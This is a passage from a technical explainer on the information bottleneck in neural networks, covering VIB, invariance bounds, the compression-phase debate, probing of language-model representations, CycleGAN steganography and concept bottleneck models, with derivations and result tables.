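The information penalty in a VAE depends only on the encoder and its noise, so a designer can keep it and train the decoder to predict something other than the input. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) kept the noisy code and the KL penalty but trained the decoder to predict a label. Their method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), works for any target that a network can learn to predict, including rewards in reward models and actions in policies.

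### Deriving the loss

Tishby and colleagues' problem calls for a code with high I(Z;Y) and low I(X;Z). If β is the price of information, as in a β-VAE, the quantity to maximize is

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

Both terms are intractable for a deep network and real images, because the first requires p(y|z), the true probability of each label given a code, and the second requires p(z), the distribution of codes over all possible inputs. Alemi and colleagues substitute a model for each and show that neither substitution can make the objective look better than it is.

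For the first term, they train a predictor q(y|z). As with a probe, its average cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z), because the difference between the two is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Therefore

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of [−log q(y|z)]

H(Y) depends only on the data, so training the predictor in the usual way raises the bound.

For the second term, they choose a fixed distribution r(z), such as the standard normal, to stand in for p(z). The average KL divergence from r then splits into two parts:

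average KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

The last part is never negative either, so the average KL charge is an upper bound on the rate. Putting the two bounds together gives a loss that gradient training can minimize:

L = average of [−log q(y|z)] + β · average KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

Up to the constant H(Y), minimizing L maximizes a lower bound on the original quantity. The encoder adds noise exactly as in a VAE.

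Suppose a classifier with two equally common classes always gives the right class a probability of 0.9. Its cross-entropy is 0.15 bits, so the code carries at least 0.85 bits about the label. If the KL term averages 3 bits, the code carries at most 3 bits about the input.

When the target is the input itself, the loss becomes that of a β-VAE. For a continuous target, *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) uses a Gaussian predictor with fixed variance, which turns the cross-entropy into a squared error. *InfoCons* (2025) applies the same two bounds to 3D point cloud classifiers and learns r(z) along with the rest of the network, which can tighten the upper bound.

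### Early results on images

Alemi and colleagues first tested VIB on MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of handwritten digits. Their encoder produced 256 noisy numbers, and a linear classifier predicted the digit from them. The test error was 1.13 percent, compared with 1.38 percent for a similar network without the bottleneck and 1.17 percent for the best published result from a competing regularization method. MNIST has 10,000 test pictures, so VIB made 25 fewer mistakes than the ordinary network and only 4 fewer than the competing method.

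The best codes had a KL term of roughly 10 to 100 bits. When β exceeded about 0.01, the KL term fell below the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits, and the error rose sharply.

For ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they started from the features of a network that already classified the photographs with 80.4 percent accuracy. They added two layers and a bottleneck on top:

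| | Accuracy | Estimated information in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.4% | not measured |
| Added layers, no noise | 78.75% | not measured |
| Added layers with noise, β = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
| Added layers with noise, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |

The bottleneck recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the extra layers, but it did not improve on the original network. It also made the classifier harder to fool. Alemi and colleagues altered 30 photographs to try to make the classifier label them "soccer ball". They succeeded with all 30 on the networks without a bottleneck and with 17 on the network with one, where the changes had to be about three times as large as for the original network. The network with the bottleneck still gave the other 13 altered photographs some other wrong label.

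An estimate of 45 bits is small for a photograph, but it is more than this task needs. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, and 20 bits are enough to give each of a million photographs its own number, so a code of this size could still contain a good deal besides the class.

### How much irrelevant information can remain

The rate and the label information together limit what else a code can hold. Let N be a nuisance, a variable independent of the target Y, and suppose the encoder sees only X. Achille and Soatto prove their invariance bound from three facts.

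The code can't carry more information about Y and N together than it carries about X, since it depends on them only through X:

I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;Y,N)

The information about the pair is the information about N plus whatever the code adds about Y once N is known:

I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N)

Finally, knowing N can't reduce what the code reveals about Y. Since Y and N are independent, H(Y|N) = H(Y), while knowing N in addition to Z can only lower the remaining uncertainty about Y:

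I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y)

Combining the three gives

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y)

A 3-bit code that carries 1 bit about the label can therefore hold at most 2 bits about nuisances. In the three-bit example, a code that copies the whole input reaches this limit when the target is a.

This version holds for every code. The version in the first section, which has I(X;Y) in place of I(Z;Y), holds only if the code keeps all the information about the target. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, state the first section's version for any representation, which is too strong. If the target is a and the code is just b, then I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) is zero, although the code holds one bit about the nuisance b.

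A designer can compute a limit from quantities that VIB training already measures. The KL charge is at least I(X;Z), and H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is at most I(Z;Y), so

I(Z;N) ≤ KL charge + cross-entropy − H(Y)

when all three are averages over the same distribution of inputs. In the two-class example this gives 3 + 0.15 − 1 = 2.15 bits. For the ImageNet code, the limit can't be lower than about 35 bits. A limit that loose doesn't show that the code contains nuisances, but it doesn't rule out much either.

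The bound covers several nuisances at once only if they are jointly independent of the target. For example, if a and b are independent fair bits and the target is a xor b, each bit is a nuisance on its own, but the pair is not, because together they determine the target. The code (a, b) has a rate of 2 bits and carries 1 bit about the target, so the bound allows it 1 bit about a and 1 bit about b. The code therefore satisfies the bound for each nuisance while containing both in full.

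### What a predictive target keeps and loses

AutoVC's code can omit the speaker's identity without hurting reconstruction only because the decoder receives that identity separately. A classifier doesn't require this extra input. Any detail that doesn't help predict the label increases the KL penalty without lowering the cross-entropy, so the training objective favors removing it even if nobody has specified it. Alemi and colleagues contrast this with the variational fair autoencoder, an earlier method in which the user has to specify what the code should leave out.

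The drawback is that the loss doesn't reward keeping anything else. Achille and Soatto trained a noisy network to predict 40 attributes of faces in photographs, then trained a second network to generate photographs from the first network's internal representation. They limited the information in the first network's weights, which indirectly limits the information in the representation. As they tightened this limit, the generated faces kept the right hair color, sex and expression, but the backgrounds and hairstyles became random. The representation would therefore be of little use for a later task that depended on the background. An autoencoder of the same capacity would probably have kept some of the background, since backgrounds cover many pixels.

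A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not in general. Suppose every training picture of a cow has grass behind it and every picture of a camel has sand. The animal and the background then give the same information about the label, and a 1-bit code for either one has the same loss. The code keeps whichever the encoder learns more easily, which may be the background. The invariance bound doesn't prevent this, because a feature that predicts the label isn't a nuisance under the definition.

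A tight limit can even make matters worse. A wide code might represent both the animal and the background, so someone could later retrain the classifier's last layer on a few pictures of cows on beaches. A 1-bit code has room for only one of the two features, and if it leaves out the animal, retraining the last layer can't recover it.

If the shortcut is imperfect, an ideal bottleneck favors the real feature. Suppose two animals are equally common and the background matches the animal 90 percent of the time. Encoding the background uses 1 bit and provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, while encoding the animal provides a full bit at the same rate. This advantage helps only if the encoder can learn to recognize the animal.

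### The price at which nothing is learned

A code is better than an empty one only if it carries more than β bits of information about the target per bit of rate. If no code does, the best code is empty. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) studies when this happens. It puts β on the prediction term, as Tishby and colleagues did, so this section gives the reciprocals of its thresholds to match the VIB loss, where β multiplies the rate.

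Noisy labels lower the price that a code can bear. Suppose there are two equally common classes and someone has flipped a fraction ρ of the labels at random. A code that copies the true class has a rate of 1 bit, but with ρ = 0.2 it carries only 0.28 bits about the recorded label. Fainter codes are slightly more efficient. A code that gives only a weak hint of the true class returns up to (1 − 2ρ)² bits per bit of rate, or 0.36 in this case. Wu and colleagues' formula for label noise gives the same value, and learning pays whenever β is below it:

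| Labels flipped | Highest price at which learning pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.16 |
| 45% | 0.01 |

They tested this by training VIB networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 20 percent of the labels flipped. When the compression weight was above 0.31 (β below 3.25 in their notation), the networks did no better than guessing. Just below that weight, accuracy on the true labels rose sharply. The observed threshold is slightly below the theoretical 0.36, as one would expect from imperfect training. Networks with smaller hidden layers needed a still lower weight to learn, because being unable to tell two classes apart creates the same uncertainty as noisy labels.

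With more classes, the threshold depends on the group of examples that is easiest to learn, and average noise matters less. Wu and colleagues show that a group lowers the threshold if it is large and its labels are reliable and rare outside the group. On the full MNIST dataset, their method picked out the clearly written digits. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they used a classifier's predictions to estimate a threshold of 1.0483 in their own units, and the networks began to learn at 1.048.

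*Intelligence, physics and information* (Wu, 2020) reports that in classification, each threshold beyond the first corresponds to learning new classes. Setting the penalty on information too high may therefore make a classifier lose whole classes while it still does better than chance overall.

### When labels have no noise

If every input has exactly one correct label, β stops working as a gradual control. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove this in two steps. A code can't carry more information about the label than about the input, and it can't carry more than H(Y), so for any β between 0 and 1

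I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

A code that copies the label reaches this maximum for every such β, so changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't change the best trade-off. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates the result that, at exactly β = 1, every code that carries no surplus and at most H(Y) is equally good. Above 1, the best code is empty. A designer who wants all the label information and nothing else therefore doesn't need to choose β precisely, but one who wants a slightly coarser code can't get it by adjusting β. Almost noise-free labels cause nearly the same problem.

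Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed the pattern on MNIST, using a network with a two-dimensional noisy code. With β = 0, the code held about 8 nats of information about the image, compared with 2.3 nats in the label. At small positive values of β, the codes formed ten tight clusters, one per digit, and at high values they all merged into one. They merged at a β of about 0.45 instead of 1, which Kolchinsky and colleagues attributed to practical details of the training.

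Alemi and colleagues' MNIST network failed at a much lower β, around 0.01. Part of the gap may arise because the KL term exceeds the true rate when the codes form separate clusters and r(z) is a single Gaussian. Their results also depart from the theory at low β. In theory, any β above zero should remove all surplus information, but the KL term for their best codes was several times larger than the label's 3.3 bits. In a trained network, β therefore has some gradual effect, which comes from the approximations and the limits of training.

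To restore control, Kolchinsky and colleagues square the rate:

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)²

With noiseless labels, I(Z;Y) can equal the rate up to H(Y), so the best rate is the smaller of 1/(2β) and H(Y). On MNIST, β = 0.05 gave ten clusters, 0.2 gave six, 0.5 gave three, and 2 gave one. At β = 0.2 the best rate is still H(Y), which is enough to keep all ten clusters, so the trained networks again compressed more than the theory predicts.

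The clusters had little meaning. In one run with β = 0.5, the code gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits in a third, and other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. All ten digits are about equally common, so any grouping with clusters of eight, one and one carries nearly the same amount of information. A rate limit can force a classifier to merge classes, but it doesn't ensure that the merged classes are similar.

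### Giving the predictor side information

AutoVC's recipe also works without reconstruction. The designer gives a property S to the predictor and continues to penalize the information that the code carries about the input:

L = average of [−log q(y|z,s)] + β · average KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

The encoder still sees only X. The first two steps of the invariance proof, with S in place of N, give

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|S)

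The amount of information the code can hold about S is at most its rate minus the information it adds to the prediction. This bound doesn't require S to be independent of the target, so it can also apply when S is a shortcut, if the designer knows the shortcut and can supply it.

What takes the place of the shortcut may be a surprise. Let a be the animal and b the background, which match 90 percent of the time, and let the predictor receive b. Two codes then allow perfect prediction:

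| Code | Rate | Information about the background |
|---|---|---|
| a, the animal | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| a xor b, whether they differ | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The penalty favors the second code. It holds no information about the background, as the designer wanted, but by itself it holds none about the animal either. As with the mixed code for voice and words, replacing the side information spoils the result. Changing the background from grass to sand also changes the predicted animal. If the animal and the background were independent in the training data, both codes would have a rate of 1 bit, so the penalty would favor neither.

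If the designer lets the reference distribution depend on the side information, as r(z|s), the penalty becomes a bound on I(X;Z|S), the information that the code adds for someone who already has S. The code can then repeat S without increasing the penalty, so the pressure to remove S disappears.

### Latent actions

In video, the current frame is natural side information for predicting the next, because most of the next frame is already visible in it. A latent action model learns from video without any record of the actions behind it. Its encoder computes a small code from the current frame and the next one, and its predictor must produce the next frame from the current frame and the code. In the notation above, X is the pair of frames, S is the current frame and Y is the next.

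Genie, a Google DeepMind system that learns playable environments from video, picks the code from a codebook with 8 entries, so each step carries at most 3 bits. That is far too little to describe a frame. The bound for side information becomes

I(Z;S) ≤ 3 − I(Z;Y|S)

If all 3 bits of the code describe the change, none are left to describe the current frame. Ideally, that change is the action of the player or robot, so that a person can later choose a code and see the corresponding action.

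The loss doesn't refer to actions, however, so the code captures whichever unpredictable change reduces the prediction error most. Suppose that in each step a character moves left or right at random and a large billboard switches on or off at random. If not knowing the character's move adds 5 to the expected squared error and not knowing the billboard's state adds 50, a 1-bit code would encode the billboard, because that leaves an error of 5 instead of 50. A smaller code is more likely to miss the action, since it has room only for the largest source of error. Three billboards that switch independently would fill Genie's 3 bits. Steady motion, such as a cloud drifting at constant speed, doesn't compete for space in the code if the predictor sees enough earlier frames to extrapolate it.

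The side information can also remove real actions from the code. If the people in the videos jump at 99 percent of the pits they reach, the current frame nearly always predicts the jump, and the action adds only 0.08 bits on average. A low-rate code would then mark the rare occasions when someone does not jump, just as the code in the previous example marked a mismatch between animal and background. When people act less predictably, the code has to carry more information about what they do.

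Even a code that captures the action perfectly may not use its entries consistently. Entry 5 could mean "left" in one scene and "jump" in another, because the predictor also receives the scene and can decode the entry differently in each one. With 8 equally common actions and 8 entries, there are 40,320 possible assignments for each scene, all with the same rate and the same best prediction error. Reusing one assignment in similar scenes is probably easier for a network, but the capacity limit doesn't require it.

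A model can be trained to predict an embedding of the next frame, which is a list of numbers that another network computes from the frame, instead of its pixels. The loss then penalizes only errors in what the embedding represents. If the embedding represents the character's position but not the billboard, encoding the billboard no longer reduces the loss, but if it represents both, the distraction remains. When the embedding network trains along with the rest of the model, it can output the same numbers for every frame, which makes prediction perfect and the code useless. Freezing the embedding network beforehand prevents this, but then which changes matter depends on what that network learned earlier.

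Achille and Soatto make the general case for such targets in *A Separation Principle*. They propose that a representation should serve the control task, not the prediction of all future data, because a controller can decide whether to steer a vehicle to the right without modeling how every surface reflects light. They describe a system that did well at video games by predicting a short list of game-relevant measurements for each possible action, instead of pixels. Someone has to supply those measurements. For a latent action model, a few frames with recorded actions can play a similar role. Adding a loss for predicting those actions from the code would favor encoding the character over the billboard and would also penalize entries that change meaning between scenes.

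### Choosing what to drop with paired views

In paired-view learning, the target is a second view of the same thing, such as another photograph of an object or another recording of a speaker. The encoder computes a code from the first view, V₁, and training rewards the code for predicting the second, V₂. Anything that the views don't share is irrelevant to the target, so the pairing decides what a limited code should lose:

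| Pair | What the views share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences from one speaker | voice | words |
| One sentence from two speakers | words | voice |
| Two crops of one photograph | object, colors, lighting | position, size |
| Two crops, one with altered colors | object, lighting | position, size, colors |

The first two rows produce opposite codes from the same kind of recording, without anyone labeling a voice or a word.

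For a property N that appears in the first view and is independent of the second, the invariance bound gives

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;V₁) − I(Z;V₂)

Because the encoder sees only V₁, the right-hand side equals I(Z;V₁|V₂), the information the code contains about V₁ beyond what V₂ provides. This excess can be penalized by training a second encoder to predict the code's distribution from V₂ alone. The average KL divergence between the first encoder's distribution and the second's is an upper bound on the excess, for the same reason that the VIB penalty is an upper bound on the rate.

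Predicting every detail of the second view would bring back the problems of reconstructing pixels, so many systems use a contrastive loss instead. The network must pick the true second view from K candidates. If its average cross-entropy is ℓ bits, the code shares at least log₂ K − ℓ bits of information with the second view. With 1,024 candidates, this lower bound cannot exceed 10 bits. The contrastive loss alone does not limit how much the code retains about details found only in the first view, since the code can keep them and still identify the correct candidate. Removing them requires a separate limit on that extra information.

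The recipe fails when the pairing doesn't match the purpose. If both crops of a photograph contain the same watermark, the watermark helps to match them, so training favors keeping it in the code. If color distinguishes ripe fruit from unripe fruit, altering the colors between views makes the code lose information about ripeness. The same two neighboring video frames can favor different codes, depending on how they are used. They favor a code for what stays the same, such as the scene and the identity of the objects, when used as paired views. In a latent action model, the predictor already has the first frame, so the pair favors a code for what has changed.

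## What ordinary training leaves in a representation, and how to measure it

Most networks train without a deliberate bottleneck. A classifier's usual loss penalizes wrong labels but not irrelevant information in its layers. If training removed that information anyway, designers would have less reason to limit capacity. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether training removes it, and much of the argument is about how to measure the information.

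### The compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that training compresses representations. They trained small classifiers on an artificial task with 12 binary inputs, which give 4,096 equally likely patterns, and a yes/no label. The neurons used the tanh activation function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They ran every pattern through the network, sorted each neuron's output into bins, and calculated I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) for each layer at each stage of training.

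Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, the layers lost information about the input. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few randomly chosen examples at a time. Once the errors are small, the random differences between updates outweigh their common direction, and the weights wander among settings that keep the error low. They also believed this compression largely explains why deep networks do well on new examples.

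Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression result and then changed one thing at a time. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, measured information about the input rose throughout training. Tanh networks still compressed when each update used the whole dataset, which removed randomness from the updates. Compression also did not reliably accompany good performance on new data. Linear networks could do well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on 30 percent of the data compressed and overfitted.

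Their explanation needs only one neuron. Its input is a standard normal number, which it multiplies by a weight and passes through tanh. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, the binned output carries these amounts of information about the input:

| Weight | Measured information |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 1.15 bits |

The outputs fall in the few bins around zero when the weight is small, and nearly all fall in the two end bins when it is large, which leaves little more than the sign of the input. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. But the neuron loses no information at any weight, because tanh is one-to-one and the exact output determines the input. The measurement also depends on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. With 300 bins instead of 30, the measured information for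 a weight of 1 would be 8.2 bits.

ReLU has no upper limit at which large values pile up, so this cause of apparent compression is missing.

Saxe and colleagues did find one kind of selective forgetting. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were noise. The layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, although its total information about the input kept rising. The network was learning the useful inputs over the same period, so there was no separate compression phase. This result is more useful for controlling what a representation encodes, because it shows that total information can rise while the unwanted part falls. A designer concerned about a particular nuisance variable therefore has to measure the information about that variable directly.

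### Measuring information in a network without noise

The bins were needed because the true I(X;Z) of a noiseless network is usually either infinite or fixed at H(X). *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) shows that this also makes I(X;Z) unsuitable as a training objective. Even where it is finite, it is piecewise constant, so its gradient with respect to the weights is usually zero and can't guide training.

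Amjad and Geiger add that even a finite value would miss much of what makes a code good for classification. A code that gives every cat an even number and every dog an odd one has the same information about the label as a code that puts cats near 0 and dogs near 1,000, but only the second tolerates small errors and allows a simple decision rule. Amjad and Geiger credit the success of methods like VIB to their changes to the original objective, such as adding noise, rather than to the information bottleneck principle itself.

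Noise makes the mutual information between the input and the representation finite and dependent on the weights. If the network itself adds noise, as a VAE or a VIB classifier does, the result describes the network. If an analyst only assumes noise for the calculation, the result depends on how much noise the analyst assumes. Suppose a neuron in a linear network has an output variance of 3 and the analyst assumes noise with a variance of 1. The neuron then carries ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but the neuron now appears to carry ½ log₂ 301 ≈ 4.1 bits.

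Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe experiments with networks that add Gaussian noise to every neuron's output. These networks performed as well as ordinary ones on new data, and sometimes better. They lost information about the input during training because inputs with the same label moved into tight clusters, where the noise made them hard to tell apart. Ordinary networks also form such clusters, and binned estimates measure this clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's curves therefore showed a change in the geometry of the representation, not a loss of information.

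If the goal is to remove information, clustering alone may not be enough. A tight cluster in a noiseless code can still contain a slightly different point for every input, and a precise enough decoder could tell them apart. Adding noise to the code or rounding it afterward would lose some of the information that distinguishes these points.

### Pretraining as compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, a study from Princeton University and the company Cohere, revived the two-phase account for large language models. Sorting every neuron's output into bins would take far too much memory for such models, so they used a soft estimator that needs only one pass through the text:

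1. Choose 100 random directions in the space of the layer's vectors.
2. For each token, scale its vector to length 1 and compare it with every direction. Convert the similarities into 100 weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the closest directions.
3. Average these weights over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Do the same separately for each group of vectors that share a label, such as the current token. The average drop in entropy is the estimated information about that label.

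They divide the entropy by its maximum, log 100, so that the estimates run from 0 to 1, and then average over layers. Because the method uses only the vectors' directions, multiplying a vector by 10 doesn't change the result.

Conklin and colleagues applied the estimator to checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open models, using 10,000 samples of web text. The input X was the current token, or a run of up to four tokens ending with it, and the target Y was an equally long run of the text that followed. In the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, information about both the input and the target first rose, then information about the input fell slowly for most of training. The 1-billion-parameter model expanded in the same way but never compressed much. Pythia 1.4B, trained on only about 7.5 percent as much text, did compress, while Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training, so size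 alone doesn't explain the difference. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the size a model needs to compress depends on the complexity of its data.

In the larger models, single-token estimates showed information about the input falling while information about the following text held steady, as the theory predicts. When the estimates covered runs of three or four tokens, both fell. Conklin and colleagues think this happens because the text before a point and the text after it are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. Whatever the reason, a fall in both is weaker evidence than the single-token result that the model was discarding only irrelevant information.

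They then compared 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks, using rank correlations:

| Measured in the representations | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Next-token information divided by current-token information | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

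The ratio in the third row is Conklin and colleagues' measure of how "optimal" the compression is. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in ranks, and models from one family are not independent observations. On the benchmark for following precise instructions, the correlation was only 0.07. The strongest predictor, in the last row, measures which information a model contains rather than how little it contains. They partly explain this result by noting that the preferred answers in their data were often the more correct ones, so models that represent correctness well would do well on both measures.

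Conklin and colleagues call a model optimal when its representation holds as much information about the target as about the input, because they reason that it can't hold more. They note that the true limit may be lower. It could also be higher, because the rule holds only if the input X is everything the model has read. A model's state also depends on earlier tokens, so it could in principle carry a lot of information about the next token and none about the current one. A few of the estimates for four-token runs appear to exceed the limit, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

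### What reaches the output

In *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) looked directly for irrelevant details. They showed an image to a model that handles both pictures and text and asked it to say in one word whether a certain object was in the image. A yes-or-no reply can carry at most 1 bit. They then trained probes to predict other facts about the image from the model's hidden layers and from its logits, the scores it gives to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one.

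Their main dataset was built from 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, with clean and corrupted versions of each. They tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. The table gives linear-probe results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy is averaged over classes, and the logits are those of the tokens that scored highest across the training questions.

| | No information | Best hidden layer | 2 logits | 1 logit per layer | 15 logits per layer |
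|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the object asked about | 12% | 85% | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| Size of that object | 50% | 89% | 56% | 73% | 87% |
| Type of image corruption | 33% | 100% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Error in the number of other objects | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 |

The models have 33 to 41 layers, so "1 logit per layer" means a few dozen logits out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Probes on these logits recovered the color almost as well as probes on the best hidden layer. Some of this accuracy comes from the question, which often names the color. But the probes also recovered properties of the object that the question left out, though less accurately, and no question mentioned the number of other objects.

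The two logits for "yes" and "no" contained much less information. The table's results for Qwen don't support Fedzechkina and colleagues' claim that even these two logits reveal the level and type of corruption with high accuracy. For the other two models, accuracy in identifying the type was about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance.

An outsider could exploit some of this leakage, because many commercial services show users the 20 highest logits for each reply. Given only those 20 logits, a probe for Qwen still identified the color up to 48 percent of the time. In tests on two of the properties, probes beat chance with as few as 100 example queries and improved little beyond about 5,000.

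### Whether the two studies conflict

Conklin and colleagues report representations that are close to optimally compressed, while Fedzechkina and colleagues report that irrelevant details persist to the output. These results look incompatible because, under Achille and Soatto's invariance bound, a representation with equal information about the input and the target cannot contain irrelevant details.

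One reason they aren't is that "irrelevant" means different things in the two studies. Conklin and colleagues' target is whatever text follows. A sphere's color is irrelevant to one yes/no question but useful for a caption or a follow-up question, and a general-purpose model has to handle all three. Fedzechkina and colleagues also make this point, and leave open what the target of an information bottleneck would be for such a model.

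The measurement methods also differ widely in resolution. With 100 reference directions, the soft estimator can measure at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits in a layer. The highest value Conklin and colleagues found for information about the current token was 0.15, or about 1 bit per layer, although identifying one token out of 50,000 can take up to 15.6 bits. A probe that identifies eight equally common colors with 85 percent accuracy implies about 2 bits of information about one property of one object. The invariance bound requires a code's true rate or an overestimate of it, but the soft estimate may be far below the true rate. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their estimates are useful for comparing models on the same data.

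Pretraining can therefore make the broad arrangement of a model's vectors depend less on the current token while fine details remain readable. Neither study tracked a specific nuisance through a language model's training, although Saxe and colleagues did this for their small linear network.

### Testing a claim that information is gone

A designer who has narrowed a code usually wants to report that it no longer encodes some property. A probe may fail to find the property because the probe is too weak, so its failure is stronger evidence the harder the designer tried to make it succeed.

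A more flexible probe can be harder to train, so the best score from several kinds of probe is the one to report. Fedzechkina and colleagues computed the scores a model would give "yes" and "no" if each layer in turn were its last, and used this sequence of scores to predict whether an ordinary photograph contained a person. For LLaVA-7B, a linear probe was right 71 percent of the time and a small convolutional network 93 percent. With the sequences for about a dozen variants of "yes" and "no", the linear probe did better, at 90 percent against 84.

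A probe has to be scored on new data, because a linear probe on a layer of 2,048 numbers can usually fit any labels for 1,000 examples, even coin flips. The test images also need to be absent from training, even in altered form. Fedzechkina and colleagues put every question about an image, and every corrupted version of it, in the same part of the split, because a probe could otherwise recognize an image it had already seen. AutoVC's speaker probe was trained and tested on the same data.

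Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 for probes of language models. The experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. If it predicts the random labels nearly as well as it predicts a real property, such as part of speech, its success on that property is weak evidence of how the network represents grammar.

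Control tasks guard against claiming too much about what a representation contains. A claim that a property is absent needs the opposite check, which is to show that the probe can find the property where it is known to be present. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, tested their classifier on the original speech and showed that its failure on AutoVC's code was not a general inability to recognize speakers. A stricter test would deliberately hide the property in a code, for example by combining it with another feature through XOR, and confirm that the probe still finds it.

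**Mutual-information estimates have limits.** An estimate made by counting 10,000 samples can't exceed log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, however much information the code carries. Counting can also overestimate. If every label occurs only once in the sample, each code appears to identify its label perfectly, even when the two are unrelated. Even a small amount of information can be harmful. If one speaker in a thousand is a particular person, a code that flags that person every time carries only 0.011 bits about whether the speaker is that person.

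Showing that little information remains requires an upper bound, such as the number of bits left after rounding or the average KL divergence. If the bound is low enough, no probe can recover much information, including probes nobody has thought of.

**A representation can contain a property that the network doesn't use.** If a code is (a, b) and the network outputs a, a probe will find b, but flipping b never changes the output. Changing part of a representation and observing the result is called an intervention, and it tests whether the network uses a property. SpeechSplit's developers intervened by replacing one encoder's input and listening for what changed.

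Interventions can also miss a property that the network uses. If a code stores the property twice and the network can rely on either copy, erasing one has no effect. An intervention may also create a combination of properties that never occurred in training, and the network's response may reveal little about normal use. The right test depends on the claim. For privacy, a property that is present but unused is still a leak, because someone else can train a probe to recover it. If the concern is that a classifier relies on the background of a photograph, the test should measure use.

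### Information in faint patterns

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports a case that would have passed most casual tests. CycleGAN trains two networks together. Here, one turned aerial photographs into street maps and the other turned the maps back into photographs. The loss required the maps to look like real maps and the rebuilt photographs to match the originals. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the map should have acted as a bottleneck.

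Yet the rebuilt photographs contained details, such as marks on roofs, that nobody could see in the maps. The first network had encoded them in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern, and the second had learned to decode it. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so changing each by at most one step out of 255 can store 196,608 bits without any visible difference. Requiring the image to look like a map therefore hardly limited how much information it could carry.

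The same thing can happen in a hidden layer. A number that varies a thousandth as much as its neighbors can still carry a lot of information if the code has no noise. A plot of the largest directions of variation won't show this information, and neither will a probe trained with a penalty on large weights, unless the experimenter first rescales every number to the same spread, as Fedzechkina and colleagues did. Noise or rounding coarser than these small variations would remove the information. Without such a limit, even a part of a code meant to hold only a named concept can carry other information in its exact values.

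## Assigning named concepts to parts of a representation

A designer who has labels for the properties can decide in advance which part of a code will stand for which property, by training each part to predict one of them. None of the limits described so far allows this. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that first predict a list of named properties, called concepts, and then predict the final label from those predictions alone. A radiologist could check whether such a network had found a bone spur in an X-ray, correct the prediction if it was wrong, and see how the diagnosis changed.

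### How a concept bottleneck model works

The designer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to one number per concept, and adds a loss for each number's error:

L = label loss + λ · (sum of the concept losses)

Joint training minimizes both terms together. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its outputs. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and receives predicted concepts only at inference.

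Koh and colleagues tested these models on knee X-rays and on CUB, a set of bird photographs. For the X-rays, the models used 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. For CUB, they used 112 yes/no attributes to predict which of 200 species a bird belonged to.

| | X-rays, typical error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
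| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

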